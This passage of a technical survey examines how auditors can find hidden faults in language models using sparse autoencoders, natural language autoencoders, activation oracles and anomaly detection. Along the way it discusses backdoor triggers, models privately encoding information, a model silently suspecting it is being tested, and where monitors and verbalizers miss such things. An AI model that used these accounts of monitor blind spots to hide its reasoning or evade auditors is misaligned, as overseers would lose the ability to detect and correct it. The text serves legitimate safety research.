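The resulting ranking agrees only partly with label scores. Human accuracy had a correlation of 0.69 with the fuzzing score and 0.50 with the detection score. Squaring these shows that the fuzzing score accounts for 48 percent of the variation in human accuracy and the detection score for 25 percent. Some of the disagreement is noise, since with about 15 trials per latent, a true accuracy of 65 percent would typically be measured as 12 points too high or too low. A list of latents that people recognize reliably but no labeling model can describe would help most here, since those would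 be candidates for unnamed or untaught misses, but correlations don't identify individual latents.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the latents much as the people did (a correlation of 0.84), but it was usually less accurate. Paulo and Belrose find this reassuring because it suggests that language models aren't detecting convoluted patterns that people can't. But the lower accuracy also suggests that AI auditors may overlook patterns that people can see.

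The test can also miss patterns that people could learn. It gives only four snippets to learn from, whereas the grandmasters who learned AlphaZero's concepts studied positions chosen to teach them. A latent that tracked whether token numbers add up to a multiple of 17 would score 20 percent, the same as a latent with no pattern.

### Latents that are active much of the time

Some latents are hard to label because they are active on so many tokens. Researchers call a latent dense if it is active on more than about a tenth of all tokens. The snippets that activate a dense latent have little in common. Some researchers have treated dense latents as a defect and changed SAE training to get rid of them.

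In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAE training creates dense latents. They erased the directions spanned by an SAE's dense latents from the layer 25 activations of Gemma 2 2B, then trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. When they instead erased the directions spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, dense latents appeared as before. Dense latents therefore result from the model's activations rather than from the training procedure.

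They then looked for the functions of dense latents in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the same model. Some track how far a token is from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. Others, in the last layers, raise or lower the probability that the next token starts with a particular letter. Some in early layers respond to nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs but not to function words such as "the". All of these are easy to describe once someone thinks to test for them.

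The latents in one group stay active over long passages but respond to different things in different texts. In one text, a latent responded to facts about casinos and its partner to a search for a buyer, while in another text the same two latents responded to healthcare and to a press conference. When Sun and colleagues gave a language model snippets from a single text, it wrote specific labels such as "Mentions of the band Greta Van Fleet or their music". When the snippets came from several texts, it wrote labels such as "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts".

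Sun and colleagues hypothesize that these latents track which of the current topics is active, a bit like the word "it", whose meaning depends on what came before. To test this, they pushed the model's activations toward one latent or the other in a pair and had a judge model compare the resulting text with snippets that activate each latent. For the eleven pairs that worked best, the judge reached no decision in at most 5 percent of cases when the snippets came from the same text, and in 53 to 80 percent when they came from other texts. That supports the hypothesis, but Sun and colleagues can't rule out that the latents represent some general property that nobody has managed to interpret.

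The researchers explained less than half of the dense latents, a smaller share than "features, not bugs" might suggest, and they suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of ordinary features. Still, the history of dense latents is a reason not to treat latents as junk just because their snippets look incoherent. A filter that uses only labels, like the one in AuditBench, would probably discard most of them.

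### Features found by their geometry

Sun and colleagues found some of these functions in the SAE's weights rather than in the snippets. They compared the directions of all pairs of latents and found that dense latents tend to come in opposite pairs. Most latents active on more than 30 percent of tokens had a near-exact opposite. A latent's activation can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative.

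In its last step, the model multiplies its final activation by a matrix to get a score for every possible next token. Certain directions barely affect these scores, yet the model's activations are large along them. Sun and colleagues also measured what fraction of each latent's encoder direction lay in the ten directions that affect the scores least. The fraction was below 0.2 for 99.6 percent of latents. Most of the rest were dense, and their snippets were hard to interpret.

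Erasing one of these latents changed the entropy of the model's output, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. The effect shrank considerably when the researchers froze the step that rescales activations just before the output. So this latent appears to help set the model's confidence through that rescaling. A person would probably not have guessed this from reading its snippets.

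The best-known example of a feature with a shape is the circle on which language models place the days of the week. In 2024 Joshua Engels, who also worked on the study of dense latents, and other colleagues found this circle by grouping SAE latents by direction and examining what each group represented together. Moving a model's activation to another point on the circle changes its answer to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. A label for a single latent, such as "Monday", doesn't show that the days form a circle.

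The useful descriptions were all mathematical: an axis with two ends, a direction that a matrix nearly cancels, and an angle. But people already had these concepts, along with the idea that weeks repeat. An auditor that only reads snippets would miss the features, but one that examined the geometry could report them in a sentence or two. These misses are failures to test for a feature or name it, not evidence that people lack the concepts to describe it.

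Labels can also be written in a formal language instead of ordinary English. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes latents in a small formal language similar to the patterns programmers use to search text. These descriptions predicted the latents' activity as accurately as English ones and were shorter and more consistent.

### What SAEs fail to reconstruct

Anything the SAE fails to reconstruct has no latent, and therefore no label. Researchers measure the loss with the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

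FVE = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x is an activation, x̂ is its reconstruction and x̄ is the average activation. As with R², a score of 0 means the reconstructions are no better than always returning the average, and 1 means they are exact. One of the better SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B scored 0.85 with about 160 latents active per token, so its reconstructions missed 15 percent of the variation.

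A dictionary can have a good FVE and still have large gaps. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, which ranged in frequency from about one example in 16 to one in 300,000. They trained four kinds of SAE on these activations. All reached an FVE of about 0.71, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions, and the best recovered 43 percent. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most frequent. The training loss favors frequent directions because missing one that appears once in 300,000 examples adds almost nothing to the average error.

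Real activations are not sums of independent random directions, so these percentages may not apply to real models. The bias toward common features probably does, which is a problem for audits because the features most relevant to a hidden trigger are likely to be rare.

The part of the activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct affects what the model writes. In 2024 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 and replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions. GPT-4 then predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power. The result doesn't show what was lost, which could be thousands of rare but ordinary facts. An auditor who has already seen a fault could make the same replacement and check whether the fault disappears. If it does, it probably depends on something that the SAE has no latent for.

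### Four explanations for a missing label

When a feature seems to resist labels, the first possibility to check is that the labeling model is at fault. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a latent that an existing method had labeled as third-person singular verbs. Text written to fit that label did not activate the latent. A labeling model trained for the task found the real trigger, the word "Hates" in film titles. People make such mistakes too. One researcher in the study by Kim and colleagues rejected the label "missing" because few snippets seemed to fit it, then noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and changed the verdict.

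Sometimes a labeling model fails because it examines the inputs that activate a latent when the latent's effects on output are easier to describe. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 9B with a detection score of only 0.6, but activating it made the model write words associated with reputation. More generally, latents with poor labels for their inputs had slightly better labels for their effects. More evidence seems to improve labels more than a stronger labeling model does. Labels from Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored little better than those from Llama 3.1 70B, and both scored about as well as a person's. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando built an agent that tests its labels on new prompts, and its labels are better than those written in one attempt.

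A latent may also respond to several unrelated things. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) lists one in SmolLM2 whose label covers file extensions such as "yaml", the initial in "M.V.P.", and the words "eyes", "dry" and "nasal". No short phrase fits all of these, though each part is easy to name. *SAGE* (2025) presents an agent that keeps several explanations for one latent and tests each, which suits cases like this.

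The remaining explanations are that the latent is an artifact of SAE training or that it tracks a real distinction that people have no concept for. Better labeling helps in neither case, so other tests are needed to tell them apart.

| Why there is no label | Does the latent recur in a new SAE? | Does intervening on it change the output more than a random direction would? | What happens with better labeling? |
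|---|---|---|---|
| Poor labeling model | Usually | Often | One good label turns up |
| Mixture of several things | Often not in the same combination | Possibly, with varied effects | Each part gets its own label |
| Artifact of SAE training | No | No | Labels stay weak or unstable |
| Real distinction without a concept | Yes | Yes | Labels stay weak or unstable |

An SAE starts from random weights, so a latent that reflects the model should reappear when researchers retrain the SAE from different random weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B from different starting weights and found that only 30 percent of the latents were shared.

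*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) confirms that latents that recur carry most of the information the model needs for its predictions. The other 70 percent have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface details of the text. But they aren't just artifacts, because as a group they occupy the same region of the activations every time. Two SAEs can divide that region along different directions, so a test that checks latents one at a time could miss an unnamed distinction there.

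**False-discovery control.** If a researcher checks thousands of latents against some outcome, many will match it by luck. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, limits this with knockoffs, which are synthetic copies of the latents. The copies have the same correlations with one another as the originals, but no connection of their own to the outcome. A classifier receives both sets and learns to predict the outcome. For each latent j, the statistic

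W = |weight of latent j| − |weight of its copy|

measures how much more the classifier relies on the original. A useless latent is as likely to get a negative W as a positive one, so the number of strongly negative values gives an estimate of how many strongly positive ones are luck.

Enkhbayar applied this to the 512 most active latents at layer 3 of Pythia-70M, a small research model, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews. The outcome was whether the review was positive. The method selected 129 latents at a setting that should keep false discoveries to about 10 percent of those selected, or roughly 13 latents.

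Enkhbayar concludes that the other three quarters are noise or spurious correlations. That is too strong, because a latent for cooking terms could be real and have nothing to do with whether someone liked a film. The test can show that a latent is relevant to a chosen outcome, but a latent that fails the test isn't necessarily an artifact. For an audit, the outcome could be whether the target model misbehaved. An auditor could then find latents that predict the misbehavior, with a known error rate, before anyone tries to label them.

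In a causal intervention, researchers erase or amplify a latent and see whether the output changes, as Sun and colleagues did with entropy. Pierucci and colleagues argue that such tests need a comparison with random interventions. Korznikov and colleagues used latents to make a model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there. On a set of such edits, their SAE with nearly random directions scored 0.73 and the fully trained one scored 0.72. A successful edit therefore does not establish that a latent is one of the model's own units.

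The unexplained half of the dense latents is probably the best place to look for distinctions that no human concept describes. The retraining experiment suggests that, as a group, these latents reflect the model rather than the SAE. But they are still only candidates, because nobody has shown that each one recurs, has its own effect and remains unexplained after a determined effort to label it.

### Models that did not learn from human writing

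Features that no human concept describes seem more likely in models trained on something other than text. In 2024, Elana Simon and James Zou trained SAEs on ESM-2, a model of protein sequences. They matched latents to as many as 143 known biological concepts, such as binding sites. They also found latents that responded consistently but matched no existing annotation.

A latent that matches no annotation may still correspond to a known concept, because protein databases are incomplete. Simon and Zou used some latents to fill in missing annotations. In those cases, biologists had the concept but had not yet applied it to that protein.

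*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied the odd-one-out test to 141 latents from Boltz-1, which predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules. Results were better than chance for only 61 latents at the 5 percent significance level, and about seven would pass by luck if none had a pattern. The other 80 may have no pattern, or one that the evaluator didn't recognize. As in language models, latents that were active very often were the hardest to interpret.

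In physics, *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports an SAE with 1,024 latents, most of which matched none of the concepts that the researchers tested. Some of the unmatched latents may still match familiar concepts that the researchers did not test.

Nobody appears to have counted how many unannotated latents biologists or physicists later explained. Such a count would help separate concepts that people had not tried from concepts they had to learn. Experts could check the new explanations in a laboratory.

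## Tests of translating internal activity into text

An SAE's labels describe latents one at a time, and anything the SAE fails to reconstruct gets no label. An activation verbalizer describes a whole activation in a few sentences, so it needs no dictionary of latents. Sentences can combine concepts, so a good enough verbalizer could express anything describable in an auditor's concepts. Verbalizers are hard to train because nobody has a set of activations with correct descriptions.

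### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use one model to describe an activation in text and a second model to rebuild the activation from that description. They call the pair a natural language autoencoder. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must have contained a good deal of information about it.

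Both models start as copies of the target. The researchers prompt the verbalizer to explain a vector, and they insert the activation h into the prompt where a token's embedding would normally go. The verbalizer then writes a text z of four or five short passages, under 500 tokens in all. In one example, h comes from the end of the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the text describes a playful verse that will probably end in "rabbit".

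The second model, the reconstructor, keeps only the target's layers up to the one that h came from. It reads z, and a learned formula (a matrix plus a constant) turns its own activation at the last token into ĥ, an estimate of h. Training adjusts both models to minimize

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

over activations from a large collection of text. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement: in the versions for open models, it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write like the ones that gave the smallest errors.

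The researchers score the result by the fraction of variance explained (FVE), a measure also used for SAEs. The autoencoders began joint training at an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and those for three Claude models ended at 0.6 to 0.8. Training the autoencoder for the open model Gemma 3 27B from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

### What the reconstruction score leaves out

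Part of the shortfall in an FVE of 0.7 comes from the length of the text, so the score doesn't mean that 30 percent of what the target represents is inexpressible in words. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model with a public trained autoencoder, an activation is a list of 3,584 numbers, or about 57,000 bits at 16 bits each. A text of 500 tokens, each from a vocabulary of about 150,000, can carry at most about 8,600 bits, and readable English carries far fewer.

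The reconstructor may also reconstruct an activation poorly from a good description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that FVE grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so longer training would probably raise it further. The verbalizer picks its words partly at random, which adds error, and some of the variation in activations is presumably noise that no description should include. Any remaining unexplained variation could be inexpressible, but the score doesn't show how much of it there is.

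The 70 percent is just as hard to interpret. Because the reconstructor is made from the target's own layers, text that resembles the target's input will tend to put the reconstructor into a similar internal state, including any features that nobody has named. Verbalizers sometimes quote the input word for word, though it is usually too long to quote in full. In the invented example of a bug that depends on the sum of a prompt's token numbers, the reconstructor could recompute the sum from a description that quoted a short prompt. This would raise the description's FVE, even though a person reading it would learn nothing about sums.

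So the researchers also tested the descriptions in five settings where they knew some of what the activation should contain. Results improved during training, but some gains were small. On a classification task, the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83 to 86 percent. The researchers suggest that the chosen layer may lack the missing information, that even a perfect verbalizer may struggle to put it into words, or that the test may be noisy.

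### Why the descriptions are in English

The loss doesn't require z to be readable. In early experiments, some runs drifted into garbled text while their FVE went up, presumably because the two models had developed a private code that served the objective.

To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues begin with supervised training. They cut texts off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 for the four or five most important features that a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write Claude's answer from the activation at the cut-off point, and the reconstructor learns to reconstruct the activation from that answer. During the joint training that follows, a penalty keeps the verbalizer from straying too far from this style.

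The descriptions therefore start from one language model's guess, written in human words, about what another might be thinking. The researchers acknowledge that this builds in unknown biases. Joint training can move the verbalizer away from these guesses, but only towards other readable English, so it produces the best English it can find for each activation, even when no English fits well. Comparing the best run that produced garbled text with the best run that produced readable text, at the same text length, would give some idea of how much the restriction to readable English worsens the results.

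Text that looks like plain English could still hide a code, for instance in the choice between synonyms. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their passages or translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. These changes lowered the FVE only slightly, so most of the information the reconstructor uses is in the text's meaning.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports a similar result with the public Qwen autoencoder. A paraphrase by an outside model typically did 2.1 percent as much damage as substituting a description of a different activation. Shuffling the individual words did 15.2 percent as much. About one paraphrase in twenty did more than 25 percent as much, and nothing in the wording showed which ones would.

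Two other rewrites lowered the FVE a lot in the tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. One condensed each description to two or three sentences, and the other removed claims that contradicted each other. The researchers expected both drops because both rewrites remove information, but it's a little odd that contradictory claims raise the FVE. The verbalizer may be approximating a state it can't describe exactly by naming several things near it, much as someone might call an unfamiliar color both green and grey. If so, an auditor who removed the contradictions would remove the best sign of an unfamiliar distinction.

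### What verbalizers have found in audits

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the verbalizer's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and even before the user mentioned vodka. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. Across five conversations, each answered in a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model would later use and rarely mentioned any other.

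Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer that someone had forgotten to translate. They searched the training data and found such examples. They had already noticed the behavior but had no theory about its cause, and they doubt they would have thought of the right question to ask. This is good evidence that verbalizers can prevent untested misses, but weaker evidence about the limits of human vocabulary, since "the user's first language is really Russian" is an ordinary thought.

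The descriptions also contain many false claims. Given a text about Korean court history, the verbalizer named a chronicle that does not appear in the text. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. The descriptions were more often right about broad themes than about details, and claims that recurred at neighboring tokens were more often right than those that appeared once. The researchers therefore looked for recurring themes in the descriptions.

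Looking for descriptions that repeat across tokens is sensible for familiar concepts, but it could hide unfamiliar ones. A verbalizer that has no phrase for a distinction may describe that distinction differently at every token, and the auditor would then dismiss every description as made up. *AuditBench*'s SAE tool has a similar weakness, because it drops tokens whose labels share no theme.

The researchers also gave a verbalizer to an auditing agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and had it investigate the model that puts chocolate in omelettes. The agent could find the root cause of the model's quirks without searching the training data, which had not been reliably possible with earlier tools. It typically prompted the model to show a quirk, ran the verbalizer on the answer, and found descriptions that attributed the quirk to known reward-model biases. SAEs trained on the same generic text had latents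 for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the root cause.

The autoencoder's training text contained nothing about reward-model errors. But both of its models started from the target's weights, and the target had been trained on documents that explained those errors in English. The verbalizer could therefore draw on those explanations. If a fault arises by accident, the target's training data may contain no such explanation.

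The choice of layer mattered too. An autoencoder trained on a layer just before the middle of the network produced text about reward models, while one trained on a layer two thirds of the way through produced text only about individual quirks. Earlier research had shown which layer to use in this case, but an auditor looking for an unknown fault would have to guess or train several autoencoders. Running one also takes a lot of compute. Each activation requires around 500 tokens of output, so the researchers consider it impractical to cover every token of a conversation longer than about 10,000 tokens.

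Agents with the verbalizer did not find significantly more quirks than agents without it. The tool mainly helped them explain quirks they had already seen, so this experiment provides little evidence that it helps agents find a wider range of behaviors.

### Telling activations apart and telling true from false

Two critiques from October 2026 argue that a description can identify an activation without being true of it. Denamganaï tested this with 40 conversations. The verbalizer described one activation from each conversation, and the reconstructor took the place of a human monitor. It converted two candidate descriptions into activations and chose the description whose activation was closer to the real one.

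At first, the other candidates were descriptions of different conversations, eight for each activation, and the right description won all 320 comparisons. Another language model then wrote new candidates by making one claim in the right description false, for example by changing "trademark" to "copyright". Against these, the right description won only 60.2 percent of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points over 35 conversations. The 95 percent interval, 47 to 73 percent, includes the 50 percent expected from guessing.

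The amount each change adds to the reconstructor's error shows why. This error is the angle between the rebuilt and the real activation, and it is about 22 degrees before any change.

| Change to the description | Added error |
|---|---|
| One claim made false, other wording kept | 0.06° |
| Light paraphrase, all claims kept | 1.78° |
| Description of a different activation | 23.86° |

The error is about thirty times larger for a true description in different words than for a false one in nearly the same words. Training on this error therefore does very little to make the verbalizer write "trademark" instead of "copyright". A person reading the description would probably believe whichever word it used.

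The reconstructor had an advantage over any human monitor because it could compare the candidates with the real activation. But the test was also too hard in one way, because Denamganaï counts every original description as true, and verbalizers produce many false claims. If the original was wrong about trademarks, the activation gave no basis for choosing it over a version that was wrong about copyright, and such cases move the result towards 50 percent. The experiment also used one small model and tested only claims about the conversation's content, which anyone could check by reading it. Claims about a model's intentions matter more in an audit, and the verbalizer might do better or worse on those.

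The other critique is philosophical. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) imagine a description with two parts. One part lists what triggers the state, apologetic words such as "sorry", and the other gives the state's purpose, to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the list of words. If the stated purpose were replaced with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only to the extent that the new words changed the rebuilt activation. Researchers would have to alter the state and see what the model does to find out which claim is true.

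In one such experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout a description, along with related words. They rebuilt an activation from the original description and another from the edited one, then added the difference to the target's own activation. When they added enough of it, the verse no longer ended in "rabbit", and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". Some of the new verses were garbled, and the researchers put the overall success rate at roughly half. Šekrst and Geld accept that such edits show a causal link, but they point out that the intervention established it, not the reconstruction score.

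The objection is valid for the score but weaker against how the researchers use the tool, since they treat its descriptions as hypotheses and check them by other means. The more serious problem is that those checks are hardest to do for hidden goals and beliefs, which auditors most want to know about.

On 10 of 16 evaluations, verbalizer descriptions indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested in more than 5 percent of transcripts. On seven of those ten, the model never voiced this suspicion. Making prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate, as expected if the descriptions were correct. But Šekrst and Geld note that the rate would also fall if the internal state being described tracked only how artificial a prompt looks.

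If the target uses a distinction of its own that mostly coincides with "this is a test", a verbalizer that has to write English will label it a test. That label will be wrong in the cases where the two differ. Hewitt and colleagues had this hazard in mind when they proposed the name "sentiment-M" for a machine's version of sentiment.

Christiano and colleagues worried about a reporter that gives whatever answer a person would believe. Reconstruction gives some protection against this, because a verbalizer that produced only what people expect would score worse whenever the activation contained something else. Results from the Qwen autoencoder suggest that this protection is strong for a description's overall subject but very weak for any single claim in it.

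### Oracles that learn to leave a concept out

Some verbalizers answer questions instead of writing free descriptions. Adam Karvonen and colleagues named these activation oracles in 2025. An oracle receives activations and a question, such as what language the text is in. Researchers train it on questions whose answers they already know.

A question lets an auditor test a specific suspicion directly, but it also suggests an answer. An oracle asked whether the target has inferred that the user is Russian might just guess yes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings of the questions shifted the scores by about 10 percent. For a conversation about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle produced a fabricated explanation about memorable brand names.

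Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that an oracle can also learn to overlook one particular concept. They trained copies of the open model Qwen3-8B to play a guessing game in which each copy gave hints about a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without saying it. They then trained a separate oracle on each copy's activations and asked it for the secret word. The finding is surprising because one might expect the oracle trained on the "leaf" model to be the best at finding "leaf".

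Oracles trained on a model with the same secret were usually the worst at finding it. For models trained only on the game, an oracle trained on the original Qwen model named the secret word 94 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 35 percent for oracles trained on a model with the same secret. Accepting near-synonyms and close clues raised the last figure only to 51 percent. When a model had both "leaf" and "moon" as secrets, the oracle trained on a "leaf" model tended to miss "leaf" and find "moon", and the "moon" oracle did the reverse.

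A simple probe could identify the secret from the oracle's own activations even when the oracle failed to name it, so the information did reach the oracle. Undoing the oracle's training in layers 18 to 23 made the right word more probable again, so the training seems to have affected how the oracle turns information into an answer.

The study doesn't establish why this happens, but the training data may explain it. All the oracles were trained on the same questions and answers. Every activation used to train the "leaf" oracle carried a trace of "leaf", but the answers presumably had nothing to do with leaves, so the oracle may have learned to ignore the trace. The effect was much smaller for models that had learned to refuse questions about the secret, but all the oracles had more trouble reading those models. Bersia and Gaintseva tested only five secret words and one base model.

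Natural language autoencoders could develop a similar blind spot in another way. The reconstructor's formula includes a constant, so the reconstructor can supply anything present in every activation without help from the text. If a fault affected everything the target does, the verbalizer could therefore leave it out without making the reconstruction worse. The chocolate model shows that this doesn't always happen, but its references to reward models were concentrated at the token where its answer begins, so they were not constant. An auditor could guard against both problems by also using a verbalizer trained on an earlier version of the target, from before the fault could have appeared.

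"Leaf" is about as familiar as a concept gets, so a verbalizer's silence about something is poor evidence that no words for it exist.

### What a model can report about itself

Verbalizers are copies of the models they read, so it matters which of its own representations a model can put into words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied this in Claude models with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. It measures how a small change in an activation would change the words that the model goes on to produce. For each layer, the researchers compute

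J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

where h is an activation at that layer, h_final is an activation at the last layer, at the same token or a later one, and the average runs over many positions in 1,000 prompts. The result is a matrix. Multiplying an activation by J, and then by the matrix that the model itself uses to score possible next tokens, gives a ranked list of words that this activation generally disposes the model to say. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list in the middle layers includes "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8.

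Only around 25 of these word directions are meaningfully active at once. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that one can build from so few directions. The J-space accounts for at most 10 percent of the variation in activations.

To test whether that small share has a special role, the researchers computed an average activation for each of many concepts and split it into a part inside the J-space, which held 6 or 7 percent of the variance, and a part outside it. They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it, and they tried to change its choice by swapping in parts from another concept's activation. Swapping the J-space parts put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials. Swapping the parts outside it, scaled to the same size, did so in 5 percent.

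The part of an activation that determines what a model will report can be smaller than the part that a natural language autoencoder fails to rebuild. This is another reason not to read an FVE as the share of important information that the autoencoder preserves.

Some of the other 90 percent is also easy to put into words, and much of it appears to be grammar and bookkeeping. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of a fixed width. It broke its own lines in about the right places, so it must have kept track of their length, but no numbers appeared among the lens's top words. Replacing any count in the forties with one in the sixties did not change the line breaks. When the researchers asked the model how long a line was, numbers did appear among the top words. The model answered 46, and the same replacement changed its answer to 65.

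The model had the same information both times, but it was in a reportable form only when the question required it. An auditor may therefore be able to reveal a hidden variable by asking about it, but this again requires suspecting it first. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behavior could become automatic in the same way if training reinforced it enough. They do not consider the lens sufficient for monitoring a model's alignment.

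The lens can name only concepts that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary. "Prompt injection" shows up as two separate words, and a more abstract concept might be spread over many. At some positions, the researchers can't make sense of the top words. They haven't studied these cases systematically and can't tell whether the words are noise, concepts without a single-token name, or real content they don't recognize. Auditors could search these readouts for unfamiliar distinctions, as they could with unlabeled latents, but the readouts aren't yet evidence that such distinctions exist.

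The researchers chose the concepts for the swaps by name, so every one was something like a sport or a country. That method would exclude any concept that helps the model reason but has no word. The swaps therefore also don't show that reportable thought is limited to human concepts.

### Triggers that a model cannot put into words

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that activations may contain "unverbalizable" information, which the model can't examine or express in language. Their example is a model with an implanted backdoor, which may be unable to verbalize its trigger even though mechanistic methods can detect it. They call the concern speculative and say it does not appear to have limited their audits so far. But they might not have noticed if it had, because a verbalizer's omissions can be discovered only when another method finds the missing information.

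A trigger that a model can't put into words can still be easy for people to describe. The trigger in Khilar's small model, "Quartz ledger:", is two English words and a colon. A model might respond to it through an automatic process, like the one that counts characters in a line, without representing the trigger in a form the model could report. Missing such a trigger would be an untested miss, and an auditor who found it by other means could write it down.

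A trigger like the random mapping that Dubiński and colleagues taught to a model would be harder to describe. Even a verbalizer with full access to the relevant information would have no short English description for it. The verbalizer also cannot return nothing, because its training rewards it for writing something about every activation. An auditor would get the usual four or five passages, perhaps about the topic of the prompt, and some of them might well be true.

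## Searches of internal activity for anomalies and differences

Some methods rely less on language than a verbalizer does. They can show that a model is processing an input unusually, or that two models differ internally. People can then describe the finding, or act on it without a description. This way, an auditor might detect a distinction that nobody has a concept for.

### The normal reason for an output

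Mechanistic anomaly detection flags outputs that come from unusual internal processing, without interpreting that processing. Paul Christiano set out the idea in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), returning to the example of the diamond in the vault. Normally, the AI predicts that the camera will show the diamond because the diamond will be there. If a robber is going to swap it for a fake between two frames of video, the AI predicts the same picture for a different reason. An auditor who could test whether the normal reason applies could flag this prediction without having thought of robbers or fakes.

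The auditor starts with a trusted set, which is a collection of examples on which the model supposedly behaves normally. Let f(x) be a number that describes the model's output on input x, such as how strongly it predicts an intact diamond. For a new input x*, the auditor asks how much of the difference

f(x*) − (average of f over the trusted set)

comes from the mechanisms that already make f vary within the trusted set. If much of it comes from elsewhere, the auditor flags the output. A strange input doesn't necessarily get a flag, because the model may handle it in the usual way. An ordinary input may get one. In the invented example of the multiple of 17, a request for a payment page looks perfectly normal, but some wordings of it set off different processing.

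Christiano allows for a few bad examples in the trusted set. The auditor picks a small number ε that is larger than their likely share. Any group of mechanisms that explains at least 1 − ε of the trusted behavior might be the complete set of good ones, so the auditor flags an input if any such group fails to explain it. Suppose ε is 1 percent, and mechanisms A, B and C explain 70, 29.5 and 0.5 percent of the trusted cases. A and B together explain 99.5 percent, so the auditor flags any input that depends on C, without needing to know what C is. But the rule also flags inputs that depend on harmless mechanisms if those mechanisms are rare enough.

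New situations cause worse false alarms. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in any trusted example, a clever defense that stops a thief is a new reason for the diamond to appear on camera, just as tampering would be. Christiano warns that the method may therefore flag the defense too. One proposed remedy adds a second sensor, a pressure plate under the diamond. If the diamond is safe, its presence causes both readings, however it was protected, but if someone has tampered with both sensors, the tampering is the common cause.

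All this was a research plan. ARC had no adequate definition of an "explanation" and no way to find explanations in a large network, so experiments use statistical substitutes.

Even a perfect anomaly detector could flag a bad input only once the model received it. ARC expected that recognizing a backdoor's trigger when it arrives would be "radically easier" than finding the backdoor without being given the trigger. For Khilar's small model, a detector could help only after someone had typed "Quartz ledger:". Anomaly detection therefore suits monitoring, where users supply the inputs, better than an audit before release.

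### Distance from normal activations

A simple substitute for an explanation is distance. The auditor records the model's activations on the trusted set and measures how far each new activation lies from them. Ordinary distance is misleading here, because activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. The Mahalanobis distance d corrects for this:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

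Here x is the new activation, μ is the average trusted activation, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each entry of an activation varies and how the entries vary together. If the entries are uncorrelated, the formula divides each squared deviation by that entry's variance and adds up the results.

Take activations with only two entries, both with a mean of zero, with variances of 4 and 1 and no correlation. For the points (2, 3) and (5, 0), the squared distances are

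2²/4 + 3²/1 = 10

5²/4 + 0²/1 = 6.25

The point (2, 3) is more anomalous than (5, 0), even though it is closer to the center (about 3.6 units away compared with 5), because the second entry is rarely that far from zero. If the trusted activations follow a bell curve, 4.4 percent of normal points have a squared Mahalanobis distance above 6.25, and only 0.7 percent have one above 10.

This distance works less well when a layer has many entries. With 4,096 entries, the squared distance of normal points averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 90, again assuming a bell curve. An anomaly three standard deviations out in a single direction adds less than 10 to the squared distance, which is too little to stand out. The anomaly would have to be about 13 standard deviations out to raise the squared distance by two of its standard deviations, or about 180. An auditor using this distance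 can therefore miss a fault that causes a small shift in one direction, even though the shift would be obvious to someone who knew which direction to check.

### Models with two ways of answering

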